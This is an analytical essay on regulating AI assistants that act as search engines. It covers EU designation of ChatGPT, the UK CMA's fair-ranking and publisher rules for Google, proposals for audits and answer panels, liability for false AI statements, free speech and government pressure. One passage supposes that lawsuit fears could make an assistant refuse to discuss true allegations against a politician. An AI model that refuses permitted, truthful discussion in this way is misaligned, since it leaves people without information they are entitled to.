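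Advertisers give OpenAI "context hints", topics or keywords that guide which conversations their adverts appear beside. Olaizola Rosenblat argues that OpenAI should publish these hints in its advert repository, which would show whether a company had asked to appear beside conversations about, say, symptoms of depression. OpenAI might reply that the law covers adverts aimed at groups of people, not at topics.

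The designation does much more to expose OpenAI to inspection and penalties than to help people contest what its assistant says. Under the DSA, users of online platforms can formally complain about moderation decisions, but that procedure doesn't extend to search engines. The roofer would have to hope that a researcher or the Commission took an interest in errors like hers. Even then, the Commission could fine OpenAI only for failing in its duties across the service, not for one false sentence.

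OpenAI did not contest the Commission's view that ChatGPT is a search engine. Search Engine Journal notes that a chatbot has to meet the DMA's definition of a search engine to qualify for a share of Google's search data, so the label may help OpenAI's case for getting it. But the DMA also regulates large search engines, so Vermeulen and Lemoine think the Commission could eventually designate OpenAI as a gatekeeper if it meets the law's thresholds.

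### Britain's rules for Google Search

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has written more specific rules about how Google treats the websites it draws on. In October 2025 the CMA found that Google had "strategic market status" in general search, which lets it regulate Google's conduct there. Two of the rules the CMA made in June 2026 affect written answers.

The fair ranking rule comes into force on 17 December. The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* requires Google to use objective and non-discriminatory criteria to rank and present unpaid results, including those within AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google can't take into account whether a website advertises with it, has a contract with it, has kept its content out of Google's AI features or has exercised legal rights against Google. It must also judge its own services by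 the same criteria as other companies'. When Google launches a new feature, it can depart from that last duty for up to six months while it finds out how useful the feature is.

Google must publicly explain how it ranks results and give notice of important changes. It must give websites 30 business days' notice of changes they can act on, and 15 business days' notice of significant changes that Google can explain but websites can't act on.

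Suppose Google plans to give more weight to recent pages, which would drop a health agency's older page on statins from AI Overviews. The agency could avoid this by updating the page, so it would probably get 30 days' notice. If the page dropped out anyway, the agency could send Google feedback, but the feedback would have to be about harm to a market, not just the agency's own position relative to other sites. Google has to pass the feedback to the CMA if at least 50 publishers object within 30 business days of the change. Anyone who puts content on the web counts as a publisher.

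A website has stronger rights when Google's staff have penalised it by hand. It can ask Google to reconsider, and the CMA's *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026) sets a standard of 14 business days for a reply. A site that Google's staff have removed from the search index can also use an alternative dispute settlement procedure. But the roofer could use these procedures only to complain about how Google treats her website. Neither helps a person whom an AI Overview describes falsely or a reader it misleads.

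The CMA dropped a proposed initial independent audit of Google's ranking processes, which Google had called unnecessary and inefficient. Google will instead submit an implementation plan and regular reports, and the CMA can still commission an outside expert if it has concerns. The CMA will also investigate whether Google's policies are harming British markets, a task it had planned to give Google. This is probably an improvement, since Google would have been judging its own conduct. Dropping the audit is harder to defend, because outsiders will find it difficult to check what Google reports.

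Under the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), Google must let websites withhold content from its AI without changing how it treats them in ordinary search results. The controls cover training, fine-tuning and grounding, in search and in other products, including the Gemini assistant. For its AI search features, Google must also credit sources clearly and accurately, and give websites figures on how users engage with their content. The CMA was not persuaded that publishers needed a special procedure for complaining about how Google credits them.

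Apart from these controls, Gemini is outside the British rules. The CMA left the assistant out of Google's designation because the proportion of people using it "in a way akin to general search" was "very low", according to Press Gazette's *Google search AI Overviews, AI Mode and Discover designated for UK regulation*. The CMA said it would keep this under review. DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, and the publisher of the Guardian wanted Gemini included. A newspaper can currently stop Google from using its search content in Gemini, but it can't insist on fair treatment there.

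The Knight-Georgetown Institute (KGI, 2026) told the CMA in March that the rules the regulator had proposed would do little to open up distribution, data or syndication. Britain has so far concentrated on ways to inspect and contest what Google does, whereas Judge Mehta's remedies concentrate on ways to leave Google for a rival.

### Proposals for neutrality and transparency

Besanson and Celani propose that makers of AI assistants keep records of their models' choices. Neither the EU nor Britain requires these records, which are part of a wider plan they call Neutral Inference (inference means running a trained model). The plan's rules would apply to a company only if other businesses relied on its model and couldn't easily switch, the company competed with those businesses, and it could give them worse service without changing its prices.

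Such a company would also have to give its customers the same quality of service as it gives its own products, and offer similar customers similar terms. Auditors would run standard tests, disputes would go through a fast procedure, and fines would depend on the company's revenue from running models. Besanson and Celani want rules that can detect small, persistent disadvantages, because a company might prefer its rivals to be "living but not thriving". Their products would then make its platform more useful while posing little threat.

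These rules would give a travel app that depended on someone else's model a right to inspect and contest, backed by penalties. The app's users would benefit only indirectly, and the roofer would not benefit at all. The proposal also suits Europe better than the United States, where courts are reluctant to make companies deal with their rivals.

Wen and colleagues focus more on the reader, and suggest giving assistants a "Why this answer" panel and an "Alternative evidence" button. For a question about rent control, the panel could show the passages behind each claim, and the button could show the results of a separate search. Asking the assistant to explain its answer is a poor substitute, because the explanation comes from the same hidden process as the answer.

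Most people would probably ignore the button, given how rarely they click the sources in Google's AI summaries. But it would be worthwhile even with few users, because a journalist or the roofer could use the panel to find the page behind the assistant's mistake and ask its owner to correct it.

Wen and colleagues also want auditors to ask several assistants the same questions every day for two weeks, then weekly, and record the answers and sources. Auditors would need several wordings of each question, because slight rewording led to different citations in a small test with 30 pairs of queries and seven models from OpenAI and Google. With the Gemini models, rewording changed the cited websites for every pair.

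They also propose labeling answers that rely on commercially motivated sources. They would apply the label only where the evidence is clear, such as a page with a sponsorship tag or a link that earns its owner a commission. This would miss a fake review on a discussion forum, but a looser rule would label many honest pages. Even an accurate label could make readers distrust a true statement, so they recommend testing different wordings first.

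### Who is liable for a written answer

A company that hosts other people's posts usually isn't liable for everything in them, because somebody else wrote the words. This protection is known as safe harbour. If a search engine links to a false newspaper article about the roofer, she can sue the newspaper, but if the false claim originates with an assistant's model, there may be nobody to sue except the assistant's maker.

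Stan argues that calling ChatGPT a platform would have implied that a model's output is third-party material, which might have helped OpenAI claim safe harbour. The Commission avoided that implication by calling ChatGPT a search engine, but the label doesn't settle who is liable for an answer.

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability for information that someone else provides. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that this protection would not cover text written by AI, but the court decided the case without ruling on that question.

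OpenAI won an early American case in a Georgia court in May 2025 without needing Section 230. ChatGPT had generated a false statement for a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling money from a gun rights group. The court found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the statement as fact, partly because OpenAI warned users about errors and the journalist soon established that the statement was false. It also found no evidence that OpenAI had been negligent.

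The Regional Court of Hamburg took a different approach in September 2025. xAI's Grok had falsely stated that the campaign group Campact received taxpayers' money. The court treated the statement as xAI's own and issued a preliminary injunction against the company. The order was provisional, and German law on false statements differs from American law, so the two rulings don't directly conflict.

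In 2025 Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, also sued Google over an AI Overview, alleging that the summary falsely said the state's attorney general was suing the company. The case resembles the roofer's problem, because people looking for a contractor may read such a summary without choosing to consult an assistant.

The Georgia court's reasoning may not protect companies indefinitely. A warning that an assistant makes mistakes is less convincing if the company also advertises the assistant as a reliable source of medical or legal information. The journalist in that case also checked the claim, which most people don't do.

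Liability lets people contest what an assistant has said about them and seek a penalty, but only if they find out about it. Campact could see Grok's statement because it appeared publicly on X, whereas usually only one person sees a ChatGPT answer. If one answer in 10 million contained a damaging falsehood about someone (a made-up rate), ChatGPT would have produced about 120 a day at its early-2025 volume of 1.2 billion queries a day. Most of the victims would never know.

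Defamation law also does little about omissions. If an assistant leaves out the best argument against rent control, nobody's reputation suffers, so nobody can sue for defamation. Stricter liability could even lead to more omissions, because a company afraid of lawsuits might make its assistant refuse to discuss true allegations against a politician.

One compromise would hold a company liable if it was careless, or if it let its assistant repeat a false claim after someone reported it with evidence. The roofer could then get a correction without proving how the error arose. But companies would need a way to check these reports, or the politician would use the same procedure to remove the true allegations.

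### Judging answers when nobody agrees on the right one

Auditors can test much of an assistant's behavior without a neutral answer to compare it with. Critics of neutrality duties argue that no such answer exists, and they are right about questions like whether a city should bring in rent control. Auditors can still check whether a cited page supports the sentence that cites it, whether swapping two companies' names changes a recommendation, and whether an assistant describes its maker's legal troubles as frankly as a competitor's.

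Rules can also forbid particular reasons for a choice. The CMA doesn't have to know the ideal ranking of newspapers to stop Google from demoting one for suing it. A general duty to be "objective" is harder to enforce. Several companies asked the CMA to define the word or tie it to standards that outsiders could verify, but the CMA considered the plain meaning clear enough. This leaves Google a lot of discretion.

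Regulators could require companies to publish the instructions they give their models about disputed political questions. Users could then decide whether they trust a company's approach. On these questions, letting users switch assistants is a better safeguard than fining companies for slanted answers, because a regulator that imposed fines would have to decide what a fair answer was.

### Disclosure and manipulation

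Publishing how an assistant picks its sources could help people who write fake reviews. The CMA accepted a version of this argument and does not expect Google to reveal information that could lead to manipulation or significantly harm its legitimate business interests.

But firms that sell influence over AI answers already work out much of this by trial and error, so secrecy hinders a small newspaper or a university researcher more than a well-funded marketing firm. Publishing the results of outside tests gives manipulators little that they couldn't find out themselves.

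A company can share more sensitive details, such as the exact weight its assistant gives to a page's age, with auditors and approved researchers in confidence. The company shouldn't be the only judge of what is sensitive. If Google could withhold any detail by saying that websites could use it to manipulate results, its public explanations might contain only what websites already knew.

### Free speech

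American law may protect some of an assistant's answers from regulation. In 2014 a federal court in New York dismissed a suit that accused Baidu of leaving pro-democracy material out of its search results in the United States. The court held that the First Amendment protected Baidu's editorial choices. An assistant's maker could argue that choosing what to put in a written answer is at least as expressive as ranking links.

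Courts haven't settled whether that argument works for AI. In a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined in 2025 to hold at that stage that the output of Character.AI's chatbots was speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case won't produce an appeals ruling on the question.

Even if answers are speech, companies can be liable for defamation and for misleading consumers. A duty to keep records for an auditor interferes less with speech than an order to change an answer, though American courts sometimes strike down disclosure requirements. The Baidu ruling is a much greater obstacle to any law requiring an assistant to present both sides of a political dispute.

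If OpenAI uses the free-speech defence and says that ChatGPT's answers are the company's own speech, it will find it harder to say that somebody else provided the information. It could try to argue that only its choice of sources is its speech and that the words come from the sources, but that would be difficult for a sentence that appears in none of them.

### Governments that want to steer answers

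Powers to correct an assistant could also be used to control what it tells people. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. The order included the government's own view of which ideas were biased, with diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology that gets in the way of accurate answers.

The order covers federal purchases, not the assistants companies offer the public, and suppliers can meet part of it by disclosing their models' instructions. But a company may not want to maintain a separate model for the government. If it changed its main model to win a contract, the government's preferences could also affect the answers the public gets.

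The European rules carry a similar risk. The DSA requires large services to deal with threats to elections and civic discourse, and a future Commission could use that duty to press OpenAI to play down an opposition party's claims. The safest way to limit such pressure is to confine regulators to matters like false citations, hidden payments and unequal treatment of companies. Regulators should also have to publish their demands and defend them in court.

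Even without formal powers, officials could make requests of AI companies that the public never hears about. Such pressure is easier to apply when two or three companies answer most questions. The competition remedies help because a government would have to persuade more companies, and people could compare the answers of a company that refused with those of the others. They help less if all the companies want the same government contracts.

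### Supervising many small companies

Breaking up the market could make supervision harder. The DSA's strictest duties apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly EU users. Ten assistants with 40 million each would all be exempt, though together they might answer more questions than ChatGPT does.

A small company's mistakes reach fewer people, and basic testing is cheap. Wen and colleagues estimate that an audit through developers' interfaces costs roughly $50 to $300. Auditing 50 assistants at $300 each would cost $15,000 in fees. A regulator could easily afford to test a sample, although staff would cost more and the answers that developers get may differ from those in the public app.

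Requiring every small company to commission annual audits and hire compliance staff would be much more expensive and could drive out the competitors that the other remedies are meant to help. Small companies could instead have a few basic duties, such as disclosing which model and search index their assistants use, correcting proven errors about people and labelling adverts.

Naming the model and index would also help regulators identify the few suppliers that many small assistants may depend on. A regulator could then set its threshold by the number of people a model reaches across all brands. The count for Google's models would include Siri's users as well as Gemini's, and a little-known developer whose model ran inside dozens of travel and banking apps could face the strictest duties even if it had no assistant of its own.
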